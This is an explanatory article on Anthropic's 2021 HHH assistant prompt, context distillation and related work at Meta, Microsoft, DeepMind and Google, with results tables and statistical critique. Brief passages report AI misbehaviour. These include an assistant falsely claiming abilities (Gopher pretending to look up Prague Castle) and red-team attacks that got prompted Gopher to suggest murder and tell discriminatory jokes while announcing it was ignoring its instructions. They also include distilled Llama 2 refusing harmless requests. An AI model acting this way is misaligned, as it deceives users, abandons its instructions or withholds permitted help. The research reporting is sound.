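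Lambada scores were also very sensitive to formatting. The official version has no capital letters and puts spaces before the full stops, and switching to a cleaner version changed accuracy much more than the HHH prompt did. The researchers thought this sensitivity might itself be an alignment problem, since a model that can predict the word should do so in either format, but the prompt did nothing to reduce it. The two tests support the claim that the prompt only slightly reduces large models' performance. The reduction shrank with model size only in the test with the extra sentence.

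### Which assistant people preferred

For the last test, Askell and colleagues hired workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to talk to the models and rate their answers. The workers' instructions, which jareddk posted with the prompt, were to treat the AI "like a friend or an expert" and ask for help with any task involving text, such as explaining a legal contract or comforting a parent whose daughter has left for college. Two models answered each message, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest answer. The researchers shuffled the positions of the two answers and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that workers could not recognise the large model by its delay.

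Models of five sizes took part with the full HHH prompt. The two largest also took part in two other versions, one with a shorter prompt and one with the prompt's effect trained in, and the total of about 6,000 comparisons includes these. The win rates between neighbouring sizes of the fully prompted models are below, with the Elo lead that each implies on the usual chess scale:

| Larger model | Smaller model | Larger model's win rate | Implied Elo lead |
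|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 200 million | 66% | 115 |
| 3 billion | 800 million | 60% | 70 |
| 13 billion | 3 billion | 66% | 115 |
| 52 billion | 13 billion | 55% | 35 |

The scores that the researchers fitted to all the pairs rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely rose after that. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models each beat the 3-billion-parameter model 66% of the time.

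Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the raters, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. This is plausible, because telling two fairly good answers apart often requires checking facts. But the win rates are also consistent with two other explanations. The workers may have set tasks that a 13-billion-parameter model could already do well enough. Or the prompt may have held the largest model back by having it imitate an assistant whose answers are no better than the ones Olsson and Kaplan wrote.

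Every model in this test either had a prompt or had been trained to reproduce a prompt's effect. The researchers left out plain base models because those would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop at the end of their turn. That was reasonable, since raters would mostly have been comparing a conversation with text that broke the format. But without base models, the rising line shows only how prompted models improve with size, not how much of the improvement is due to the prompt. Base models might have improved faster, slower or at the same rate.

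The only hint of how much the extra example conversations helped comes from testing the full prompt, which had 14, against a short prompt with one, on models of the same size. The short prompt won 44% of comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion. The other 13 conversations therefore added about 42 Elo points for the smaller model but only 21 for the larger.

This is very weak evidence. If the researchers had spread their 6,000 comparisons evenly over the 14 pairings they tested, each would have had about 430, and the standard error of each win rate would be about 2.4 percentage points. The difference between 44% and 47% is smaller than the standard error of that difference. Raters who struggled to tell the largest models apart would also have struggled with two versions of the largest model, which pushes the 52-billion figure towards 50%. The comparison also measures only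 what the longer prompt adds to the short one. Most of the benefit of prompting may come from the first conversation, which sets the format.

### Why a prompt might help larger models more

Askell and colleagues attributed the growing gain to in-context learning. Larger models are better at inferring from their input what kind of text they are in, so they "more efficiently recognize the implicit framing" of the prompt. They called the result "mildly encouraging but unsurprising", writing that larger models do better at most things and that there was no reason to expect simple alignment tasks to be an exception.

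Better in-context learning in large models would explain the main test, but it fits the less favorable readings of the other tests equally well, because it would also let a large model act on the word "non-toxic", or on a claim that a function works. It could even explain a benefit that shrinks as models grow. A large model that can work out the assistant's character from one conversation has less to gain from another 13, and the short-prompt results point in that direction. The explanation therefore predicts that large models will get more from a little text, but whether they also get more from a lot of text depends on how much is left to learn from it.

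The researchers did not expect a prompt to be enough for alignment. They called its effect modest relative to that goal and warned that stronger interventions might have greater drawbacks. Their deeper worry was that an assistant might put on "an honest-seeming facade" copied from its training data, for instance by falsely implying that it can book a flight, rather than be honest about its own abilities.

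The prompt's third conversation shows how this could happen. A user asks about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996, and the assistant replies that its memory is "a bit hazy". When asked what it does remember, it gives the winning party and its exact number of seats, and asks the user to check them. Olsson and Kaplan decided how hazy the assistant's memory should be, so a model that copies the conversation learns to sound hesitant about such questions however accurately it can answer them. It might hedge about facts it could predict reliably, or add a modest remark to an invented answer. A larger model could copy the hesitant tone more convincingly, and a test that rewards expressions of humility would then rate it as more honest.

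They also doubted whether prompting would carry over to systems trained further with other methods, including reinforcement learning, because these systems no longer simply predict how a text continues.

### Readers' responses

Early readers on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with AI safety researchers, mostly welcomed the results. One took them as support for a hopeful version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different systems learning about the same world arrive at similar concepts. This reader thought that more capable AI systems have better internal models of human values, and that a small amount of training can connect those models to behaviour. The reader relied especially on the harmlessness scores, arguing that because the prompt contains no refusals, larger models were doing more than matching its format.

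The scores are too ambiguous to support such a strong conclusion. If a model can pick out the harmless reply by its tone, its success is not evidence about its concept of harm. Choosing between two ready-made replies is also much easier than resisting a user who is trying to get something harmful, and the prompt was a weak defence when Anthropic tested it against such attempts in 2022.

Another reader pointed out that nobody had optimised the prompt, so the results were likely a lower bound on what prompting could achieve. This is a good argument about the level of performance, and the TruthfulQA footnote supports it, but it does not extend to how the benefit of prompting changed with model size. A shorter, simpler prompt might have avoided confusing the small models, and the benefit would then have grown less with size. The same reader worried that as models became more capable, people would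 find them harder to judge. If Askell and colleagues were right about their raters, this had already begun at 13 billion parameters.

The prompt attracted new interest after chatbots had become common. *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay of about 17,000 words, discusses the nature and history of the HHH assistant persona. One LessWrong commenter summarized its core insight as the idea that developers built the assistant character from a "highly underspecified starting point", and that what people say about language models then filled in part of the rest. The HHH prompt fits this description. It has a few lines of adjectives and 14 conversations, and the model has to predict everything else about the character, including what it would do when someone asks for help with a crime.

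This suggests another explanation for the harmlessness scores. The models may have refused to endorse harmful replies because they had learned from pretraining text that polite, careful characters don't help with murder. Larger models would have learned more about such characters. The benefit of the prompt would then depend on the pretraining text as well as on model size, and a company that pretrained on different text might find a different trend.

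Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much that early influence matters in modern systems. Evan Hubinger, replying to nostalgebraist, argued that later training is strong enough to outweigh whatever pretraining suggests about how an AI behaves. That argument does not apply to the prompted base models of 2021, which had no later training, so only the prompt and the pretraining text determined the assistant's character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* later described assistants in general as characters that a language model simulates, and credited the idea to nostalgebraist among others.

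Another commenter, janus, argued that text from earlier chatbots strongly influences the models trained on it. If that is right, repeating Anthropic's experiment with a recent base model would not give a clean comparison. The 2021 models had to infer from the prompt what an AI assistant was like, whereas a recent model will have been pretrained on text from many assistants and might need only the first line of the prompt.

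## Context distillation: training a prompt's effect into the weights

The HHH prompt filled most of the context window, and the models had to process it in every conversation. Storing and reusing some of that computation takes memory and does not free any space in the window, which also limits how long a prompt can be. Askell and colleagues therefore used a method they called context distillation, which trained the prompt's effect into the models' parameters so that a model would behave as if the prompt were there. At every size except the largest, the distilled models also had help from a larger model, so their results do not isolate how the prompt's benefit changes with model size.

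### Training on a prompt and conditioning on it

Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text would be the simplest way to replace the prompt, but it has two problems. The text is only 4,600 words long, so a model that trains on it long enough to learn much may lose other abilities. The deeper problem is that training on a text changes the model's estimate of which texts are likely in general, while conditioning on it (placing it in the context window) changes the model's estimate of what comes next after that text.

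Askell and colleagues used counting to illustrate the difference between giving a model text as a prompt and training it on that text. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 as input assigns a very high probability to 64 as the next number. When the researchers instead trained a model on the same list and let it start a new text, it did not open with 64, since the list itself begins with 1. With enough training, the models became very confident at counting and picked up the pattern once a sequence was under way, but they never learned to begin with 64 and 65.

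Training on the HHH prompt has the same flaw. It makes the model more likely to produce conversations about salting spaghetti water, but the developer wants a model that acts as if the prompt's 14 conversations had just taken place.

### The loss, worked for one word

Context distillation trains the model on the predictions it would make with the prompt in front of it. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) || p_θ(X))

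Here C is the prompt, which stays fixed, and X is the text that follows it. The original model p₀ is the teacher, and p₀(X|C) is the probability it gives to the text after reading the prompt. The student p_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ, and it has no prompt. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. For a single next word it is

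Σ p₀(w|C) log [p₀(w|C) / p_θ(w)]

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary.

Take an invented language with three words. A user has asked whether it will rain tomorrow, and the models predict the first word of the reply:

| First word | Teacher, with prompt | Student, without prompt | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 × log 3 = 0.659 |
| Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 × log 1 = 0 |
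| Why | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 × log 0.2 = −0.161 |

The loss is 0.498, using natural logarithms. Training pushes the student's score for "Perhaps" up and its score for "Why" down equally hard, and leaves "Yes" alone, because the push on each word is proportional to the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities for it. If the student's probabilities reach 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss drops to 0.040.

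SFT on a written reply that starts with "Perhaps" would treat that word as the only right answer and lower the probability of both "Yes" and "Why". The teacher's probabilities contain more information than one sample reply because they also show how likely each alternative is.

Strictly, the formula averages over texts that the prompted teacher would write. The Anthropic researchers instead took X from existing text and calculated the loss at each token. Their student models therefore learned to match the prompted model's predictions at each point in human-written text, which is not quite the same as writing an answer of their own.

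### The 2021 procedure and its large teacher

Half of the training text was ordinary pretraining data. The other half came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The researchers put the assistant's label before each answer to make the text look more like a conversation. They also put the HHH prompt and the label that opens a user's turn before each sample of about 1,500 tokens, whichever half it came from.

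They ran the 52-billion-parameter model over all this and recorded its predictions at every token. The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, so for each position they stored only the 50 highest log-probabilities and combined the rest into a 51st category. In the three-word example, this would mean storing the probability of "Perhaps" and combining those of the other two words. The loss would then be zero whenever the student gave "Perhaps" a probability of 0.6, however it divided the remaining 0.4. Storing 50 tokens probably discards little detail, because the top 50 usually carry most of the probability.

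They then trained models of all seven sizes on these stored predictions, which came from the prompted 52-billion-parameter model. Only the largest model therefore learned from itself, as the formula describes. The smallest, with 13 million parameters, learned from a model 4,000 times its size.

Training a small model to match a large one's predictions is a standard technique, called distillation, and it can improve the small model without any prompt. The gap that a student with N parameters had to close has two parts:

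log [p₅₂(x|C) / p_N(x)] = log [p₅₂(x|C) / p₅₂(x)] + log [p₅₂(x) / p_N(x)]

The first term on the right is the prompt's effect on the 52-billion-parameter model. The second is the difference between the large and small models without a prompt, and it disappears only when the two models are the same size. The prompt's effect on the small model, log [p_N(x|C) / p_N(x)], does not appear.

This could distort a size trend in either direction. The HHH prompt seemed to confuse small models, and a distilled small model runs without it, so distillation could make the benefit at small sizes look larger than it was. But a very small model may be unable to match the predictions of a 52-billion-parameter one. Training the small models on the unprompted teacher's predictions for the same text would have separated the two parts, but Askell and colleagues report no such control.

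### How the distilled models did

Distillation worked about as well as keeping the prompt on many tests, though not all. It lowered performance on Lambada by the same small amount. In the larger models, it reduced toxicity about as much as the prompt did, and after toxic openings the reduction again grew with model size. The distilled models also received the request for something "non-toxic", so the doubts about that test apply to them too. But their input did not include the 14 conversations, so any part of the trend that the request doesn't explain came from what they had learned in training.

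On the HHH test questions, distillation beat fine-tuning on the prompt's text, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers put two example conversations before each question. The counting experiment, in which a model trained on the numbers from 1 to 63 counts well once a sequence has begun, suggests why. A model trained on the HHH prompt may likewise have learned how the assistant talks but need a cue that it is in such a conversation, which two examples would provide. A developer willing to keep a short prompt might therefore have gained little from distillation.

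The crowdworkers slightly preferred the fully prompted models to the distilled ones. The distilled model won 46% of comparisons against the prompted model of the same size at both 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, a deficit of about 28 Elo points. Askell and colleagues called this weak evidence that distillation had made the models somewhat worse. Either result alone could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for both.

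The 13-billion-parameter student had a teacher four times its size, but relative to its prompted counterpart it did no better than the 52-billion-parameter model, which was its own teacher. But the raters could barely tell the two prompted models apart, so by their judgement a larger teacher had little room to help. They did not rate any smaller distilled models, which a larger teacher should have helped most.

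With these raters, the short prompt with one conversation did about as well as distilling all fourteen conversations. The main benefit of distillation was therefore to free the context window with little loss of quality. Anthropic used the distilled 52-billion-parameter model again in 2022 as a reference for its RLHF models. The researchers also suggested distilling repeatedly, which they compared to giving a model a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity".

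### Distillation from a model of the same size

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) treated context distillation as a general way to teach a model new tasks. In their main version, the teacher and student start with identical parameters, so any difference between them comes from their inputs. The teacher receives detailed instructions and writes an answer, sometimes after working through intermediate steps. The student receives a shorter input, or just the question, and learns to predict the final answer. It therefore trains on text the teacher wrote, as the formula assumes. The researchers approximated the teacher's predictions with 100 randomly sampled tokens at each position, whereas Anthropic had stored the top 50.

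The first experiment used an 11-billion-parameter model that was already instruction-tuned. The teacher received a task description, four examples (two of them showing wrong answers) and the input, while the student received only the input. Averaged over ten tasks, distillation raised the student's score for overlap with a reference answer from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The student therefore recovered about three-quarters of the benefit of the instructions, and the teacher used 11.1 times as many tokens.

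They also compared distillation with training on the examples themselves, which is close to Anthropic's comparison with fine-tuning on the prompt. The task was to turn an English question into a database query, and the model had 6.7 billion parameters. Without examples it got 0.3% of the queries right. With them, accuracy depended on how the model used them:

| | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
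| Examples in the prompt | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Context distillation | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Training on the examples | 13.4% | 18.9% |

Distillation had the advantage of giving the student many more than four or eight examples to learn from, which also explains why it works. The model generated further questions and the prompted teacher answered them, so no more human answers were needed.

Distillation also let Snell and colleagues use more examples than the context window could hold. On databases where only four examples fitted, they gave the teacher a random four out of eight each time it answered, while the student still had four in its own input. Accuracy rose slightly, from 14.2% to 16.2%.

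In another experiment, the teacher added numbers of up to eight digits by writing out the steps, and a small student learned to give the sum directly. The student's accuracy rose from 0% to 94.7%. Training on the same data in two more conventional ways gave 72% and 61%. When the experiment was repeated with the 11-billion-parameter model, accuracy on direct addition rose only from 1% to 17%, although accuracy on simple word problems involving addition rose from 17% to 30%. The two runs differed in too many ways to show the effect of model size. For instance, the small model trained only on addition, while the large one also trained on 65,536 examples of other tasks to prevent forgetting.

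The training text can determine what a student learns from a distilled prompt. Snell and colleagues taught a model to link index numbers to four classification tasks and then reassigned the numbers. When each number came only with inputs from its own task, the student scored 68% on average with the right number and 61% with the wrong one. It had mostly learned to recognise the type of input and ignore the number. When the researchers mixed the inputs, the student scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one.

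Each of these experiments used one model, so none of them shows a trend with size. Snell and colleagues expected distillation to become more useful as models got better at learning from their input. They found that explanations tended to help the distilled student more on tasks where they had helped the prompted teacher more, with a correlation of 0.75. This correlation is across tasks, but if it also holds across model sizes, the sizes that gain most from a prompt should also gain most from distilling it.

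### Safety training in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used context distillation in a major release, but only on selected examples. The researchers took prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe answers and put an instruction before each one, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". They generated these instructions automatically from adjectives like "respectful" and "wise". They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers to these prompts, with the instructions removed. This is simpler than Anthropic's method because the student learns from the words of one answer rather than the teacher's full set of probabilities. In one example, when asked for a silly guide to convince someone that the Moon landing was faked, the model with an added instruction declines and gives a short lecture on misinformation.

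The instruction raised scores from a safety reward model, and an instruction written for the type of risk raised them more. The gains were largest where the original answer had been bad, but good answers could get worse because the model tended to overemphasise the instruction and fall back on generic concerns. Distillation could also make the model refuse harmless requests. The Meta researchers therefore used it only on prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, and kept a new answer only if the reward model scored it higher than the old one.

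The choice of training examples matters in context distillation because even a good prompt does not suit every situation. A developer can remove a prompt from the context window when it does not fit, but once its effect is trained into the weights, the model behaves that way everywhere unless the training examples show it where not to.

*Llama 2* contains no comparison of distillation across model sizes. It does give scores for the base models and the finished chat models at four sizes. These are the percentages of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative:

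| Parameters | Base model | Chat model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.29 | 57.04 | 23.75 |
| 13 billion | 41.86 | 62.18 | 20.32 |
| 34 billion | 43.45 | 67.20 | 23.75 |
| 70 billion | 50.18 | 64.14 | 13.96 |

The gain does not grow with model size here, and is smallest in the largest model. Most of it probably comes from SFT and RLHF, since distillation was only a late refinement. A prompt may also have raised the chat models' scores. According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Meta ran all its evaluations with a safety prompt because it improved safety further even after distillation. Meta shipped this prompt as the default, then removed it from its official code after the launch, giving up some safety for more helpfulness.

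### Learning from the student's own answers

In all the methods so far, the student trains on text that people or the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, and it has had no practice at recovering from those. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead train the student on its own answers, which it writes without seeing the prompt. The teacher then reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and at each token the loss compares the two models' predictions for what comes next. "On-policy" is a reinforcement learning term for training on the model's own behaviour.

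They also reversed the KL divergence, so that the loss at each token is

Σ p_θ(w) log [p_θ(w) / p₀(w|C)]

The reversed loss weights each word's contribution by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. In the three-word example, the total rises only from 0.498 to 0.585, but the largest contribution shifts from "Perhaps" (0.659), which the student gives too little probability, to "Why" (0.805), which it gives too much. The reversed loss therefore mainly penalizes outputs the student produces too often, and it doesn't push a small student as hard to cover everything the teacher might produce.

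Ye and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, distilled prompts for answering medical questions and for judging whether a statement violates safety standards. Teacher and student were the same size. The models had already had instruction tuning, so "before" below does not mean a base model. The scores are percentages correct:

| Model and task | Before, no prompt | Before, with prompt | Older distillation | On-policy distillation |
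|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |

On-policy distillation beat the older method in three of these four rows and on both tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The distilled models also beat the prompted ones. Ye and colleagues attributed a similar result on other tasks to the student's extra practice on many questions of the same kind. The comparison with prompting therefore reflects that practice as well as how much of the prompt's effect the student retained.

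Both prompting and distillation helped the smaller model more, the opposite of Anthropic's 2021 result. The smaller model also started lower, and on the medical questions both models reached about the same score. The smaller model's starting score of 30.7% on safety is suspicious, because guessing between two answers would give 50%. The model may have been answering in a format the scoring could not read, in which case much of its 52-point gain came from learning the format.

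Ye and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly, using mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved some problems and wrote itself general advice, for example that modular arithmetic often reveals repeating patterns. With this advice in its prompt, its accuracy on new problems rose from 75.0% to 77.6%, and after on-policy distillation it reached 79.7% without the advice. They also used this model as the teacher for students with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Distillation improved both students, but putting the advice in their prompts could make them worse.

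The prompt and its distilled version show different trends with size. The advice appears to help large models and hurt small ones when given as a prompt, but to help models of every size when distilled. The teacher-size problem of 2021 applies here too, since the small students may have gained from an 8-billion-parameter teacher even if it had received no advice.

The gains here may also be somewhat too high. Ye and colleagues saved the model every two steps of a 50-step run and kept the version with the best test accuracy. The best of up to 25 versions will look better than a typical one, and the undistilled models' scores did not benefit from this selection. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, more than half the difference between 77.6% and 79.7%. The text-game results are less certain still because they come from only 128 test games, though some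 of the gains were large. A 4-billion-parameter model's win rate on a box-pushing puzzle rose from 9.4% to 53.9%.

The on-policy method also caused less forgetting. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned a navigation game through the older kind of distillation, its score on a separate instruction-following test fell from 67.3% to 65.1%. With the on-policy method, it fell only to 67.1%. *Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities in Continually Trained LMs* used distillation to add knowledge from new documents without losing earlier abilities. In that work, the context is one part of a document. The teacher and student receive different parts, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions on the tokens they share.

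The teacher has to stay fixed, or at least not change with every step. When Ye and colleagues used the constantly changing student as its own teacher, the win rate on the box-pushing puzzle was 18.8% instead of 53.9%. This result supports Anthropic's choice of a frozen teacher, apart from any problems the teacher's size caused for measuring a trend.

### When the prompt comes back

*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with the on-policy method to absorb a prompt often did worse when given that prompt again, even though repeating it should do no harm. In 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, restoring the prompt both lowered accuracy and turned a considerable share of correct answers into wrong ones, a share the paper calls the harm rate.

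The 3-billion-parameter Llama model had the worst of the medical and safety results. Before distillation, it answered 60.0% of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 73.2% with it. After distillation, it answered 74.8% correctly without the prompt but only 65.3% with it. Adding the prompt overturned 15.7% of the answers that had been correct without it. For the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, adding the prompt lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 75.0%, with a harm rate of 10.8%.

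The loss allows this because it only compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with it. Training changes all the parameters, and the loss does not constrain how the changed model behaves when given the prompt. The same is true of Anthropic's 2021 loss. Askell and colleagues tried adding a small prompt after distillation, but did not report results for the distilled model with the full HHH prompt.

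Wang and colleagues proposed a second term in the loss, which penalises the student when its predictions with the prompt differ from its predictions without it. This reduced the harm rate in 12 of the 14 cases, and by 7.2 percentage points on average across all 14. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions, the harm rate fell to 1.6% and accuracy with the prompt rose to 75.3%. The penalty can hurt performance if the student has not absorbed everything in the prompt and still benefits from seeing it. On one navigation game, it cut the win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%.

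Some of the measured harm comes from random sampling. On mathematics problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 61.7% of the time without the context and 61.6% with it, yet the harm rate was 15.9%. The researchers sampled these answers at random, so a model that solves a problem four times out of five will fail one retry in five regardless of its prompt. A second run without the context would have shown how much of the 15.9% was due to sampling. The medical and safety results do not have this problem because the models always picked the most likely token. However, all the experiments used a single training run.

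These experiments also repeat part of the earlier size comparison. Wang and colleagues optimised a prompt for each model separately. On medical questions, their prompts raised accuracy by 13.2 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.4 at 8 billion, whereas Ye and colleagues had found gains of 7.0 and 3.8. The models and the source of the questions were the same, so the difference probably comes largely from the prompts. A single prompt may suit one model better than another, as the HHH prompt may have done in 2021. On safety questions, the gain from Wang and colleagues' prompts still shrank with model size, from 13.3 points to 3.4. The unprompted 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.8% on that task in their tests, about twice the earlier 30.7%, which supports the suspicion that the earlier figure was wrong.

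Distillation did not help when the prompt itself added almost nothing. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 71.2% on medical questions without a prompt and 71.4% with one, and distillation lowered its score to 69.3%. This fits the correlation Snell and colleagues had found across tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3 students of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with a fixed 8-billion-parameter teacher, and found that the harm rate on the safety task rose with student size. They suggested this was because larger students wrote longer answers, averaging 97 tokens at 8 billion parameters against 80 at 1.7 billion, which gives small differences more time to build up. The Llama models showed no consistent trend. Between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the harm rate rose from 4.8% to 7.5% on safety questions but fell from 15.7% to 10.8% on medical ones.

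## Prompted and tuned dialogue models at DeepMind and Google, 2021 to 2022

In December 2021, the same month as Anthropic's paper, researchers at DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, also prompted a base model to act as an assistant. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and compared the prompted version with one tuned on conversations from the web. Raters showed no significant preference between them. Google's LaMDA models followed in January 2022 and DeepMind's Sparrow in September. Both teams tuned their models on human judgements and got clear improvements. Only Google tuned models of several sizes. Its gain from tuning grew with model size on some measures, including whether replies made sense, but not on others, including safety.

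### What the prompts demonstrated

Gopher's prompt is much shorter than the HHH prompt. It has a few lines describing an assistant that is "respectful, polite and inclusive" and always tells the truth, followed by one invented conversation. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) adapted this prompt for Sparrow, which is based on Chinchilla, a newer DeepMind base model with 70 billion parameters. They revised the prompt after seeing how the model behaved, and added a second one that shows the assistant writing search queries and answering from the results. Google needed hardly any prompt for LaMDA, because half of its pretraining text was dialogue from public forums. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) used prompts only to give the models a role.

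| Prompt | Form | What the assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| HHH prompt | 14 conversations, about 4,600 words | To take sides on a contested question |
| Gopher | One conversation of 13 exchanges, about 800 tokens | Political opinions, medical advice |
| Sparrow, without search | One conversation of 15 exchanges | Political opinions, medical advice |
| LaMDA as Mount Everest | One greeting | Nothing |

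The assistants in these prompts also have different characters. Both Anthropic's and DeepMind's prompts include a user with a tingling limb. Anthropic's assistant covers the emergency symptoms, while DeepMind's replies "I'm not a doctor!" and tells the user to ask one. Anthropic described its assistant as humble, but DeepMind's says it is a genius when asked how clever it is.

Glaese and colleagues pointed out that their prompt, unlike Anthropic's, includes examples of declining to answer in order to avoid harm. For one experiment they also wrote a "less safe" version that left out the line about politeness and most of the careful answers, so that people could more easily get the model to misbehave. They did not report how much difference this made.

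These differences help to show whether Anthropic's trends depended on the wording of its prompt.

### Toxicity with and without the prompt

Toxicity is the best test of this. Rae and colleagues trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They tested the base models for toxicity much as Anthropic did, using about 10,000 sentence openings from the same collection. Larger models wrote more toxic text after toxic openings, but the increase levelled off at about 7 billion parameters.

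When the models wrote without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not rise with size. The increase therefore seems to come from larger models matching the tone of their input more closely, rather than from their being more toxic in general.

To test the prompted models, the researchers picked 2,000 questions from the same collection and presented each as a user's message. The toxicity of the replies fell slightly as model size increased from 117 million parameters, except after the most toxic questions. Rae and colleagues suggested that larger models might respond better to the instruction to be polite. They also noted that Anthropic had found the same effect with different models and a different toxicity detector.

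DeepMind's test was better than Anthropic's in one respect, because Gopher received only the question, with no added request for something "non-toxic". Any instruction to be polite therefore had to come from the prompt.

The two tests share a weakness. The base models continued unfinished sentences, while the prompted models answered a user. A half-finished insult is hard to complete without toxicity, but a rude question can get a bland reply. To separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of this change in task, the researchers would have needed to give the base models the same questions in a plain dialogue format. They did compare each set of scores with the 44-million-parameter model's score, which removes any difference in the starting level but not a difference in how quickly toxicity grows with model size on the two tasks.

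The prompt was also easy to get around. In one conversation, a user asked Gopher how to make someone's life hell, and Gopher first responded with a question about whether the user was sure. After the user said it was fine "just this once", Gopher generated two ideas, one of which ended in murder. Another DeepMind team used Gopher to write attacks on the prompted version of Gopher, which responded with discriminatory jokes and insults. Some responses included a statement that the model was ignoring its instructions before it did so.

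Describing the assistant as truthful also did not make it truthful. When asked about the history of Prague Castle, Gopher offered to look it up and then gave an answer, although it could not look anything up. Askell and colleagues had worried about this kind of false claim.

### Tuning on ordinary conversation

To make a tuned version of Gopher, Rae and colleagues searched their web data for text laid out like an interview transcript. They kept passages of at least six paragraphs in which two speakers, marked by labels such as "Q." or "Dr Smith", strictly took turns. They then trained the model on about 5 billion tokens of this text, though nobody had judged whether the replies were helpful or harmless.

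Raters talked to the prompted and tuned models together and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the tuned model in 50% of 1,400 ratings, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points, so it could still have had a lead of up to about 28 Elo points. Whichever reply the rater chose, some conversations always continued with the prompted model's reply, which might have helped that model by giving it a history in its own style, and others always continued with the tuned model's. The result was about the same in both cases.

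Both models had the dialogue prompt, so the experiment measured what this tuning adds to a prompt. It doesn't show how well the tuned model would have done without the prompt. The model may already have picked up from the prompt most of what it could learn from the interviews, which is how to keep to a two-person conversation.

The tuning text was also familiar. It came from the web collection used in pretraining, and by the end of pretraining Gopher had processed as many tokens from that collection as would make up more than a quarter of it. In a separate set of experiments, Rae and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on other texts and measured perplexity. This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table gives perplexity before and after fine-tuning:

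| Parameters | Wikipedia articles | Reduction | Summaries of financial articles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 30.2 → 21.9 | 27% | 20.6 → 13.0 | 37% |
| 417 million | 19.4 → 15.8 | 19% | 13.9 → 10.1 | 27% |
| 1.4 billion | 14.3 → 12.6 | 12% | 10.6 → 7.90 | 25% |
| 7.1 billion | 10.8 → 9.49 | 12% | 8.81 → 6.74 | 23% |
| 280 billion | 8.05 → 7.64 | 5% | 7.69 → 5.79 | 25% |

The gain from tuning on Wikipedia, which was part of the pretraining data, almost disappeared in the largest model, while the gain on the summaries, which were not in that data, stayed at about a quarter from 1.4 billion parameters upwards. If dialogue behaves like Wikipedia, tuning on it helped least at 280 billion parameters, and a small model might have gained more. This is a guess, because predicting text well is not the same as giving replies that people like, and DeepMind compared prompted and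 tuned dialogue at only one size.

### Tuning on human judgements at three sizes

Google's experiment is the most informative of the three about model size. Thoppilan and colleagues pretrained LaMDA models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and tuned all of them on labels and corrections from crowdworkers.

In the first stage of tuning, each model learned to predict how crowdworkers would label a reply, for instance as sensible or unsafe. The researchers used these predictions to pick 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of pretraining dialogue, and trained the models to write similar replies. Like Gopher's tuning data, these turns were ordinary conversation, but human judgements helped select them. In the last stage, the models learned to use a search system, a calculator and a translator, partly from conversations in which crowdworkers had looked up a model's claims and rewritten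 its replies.

The tuned models generated several candidate replies, discarded any they rated unsafe, and ranked the rest by predicted quality. They could then check the facts in the top-ranked reply before answering. The untuned models also chose among 16 candidates, but by probability and length. None of the models used reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged whether replies were sensible, specific to the conversation, interesting and safe. "Me too" is a sensible reply to someone who loves Eurovision, for example, but not a specific one. The researchers called a reply grounded if an authoritative source supported its claims about the world, and counted only replies that made such claims. Informativeness is the share of all replies that contain supported claims. The table gives the untuned models' scores in percent and the percentage points that the full tuning added:

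| Measure | Untuned, 2B | Untuned, 8B | Untuned, 137B | Gain, 2B | Gain, 8B | Gain, 137B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| Specific | 46.5 | 46.5 | 49.8 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
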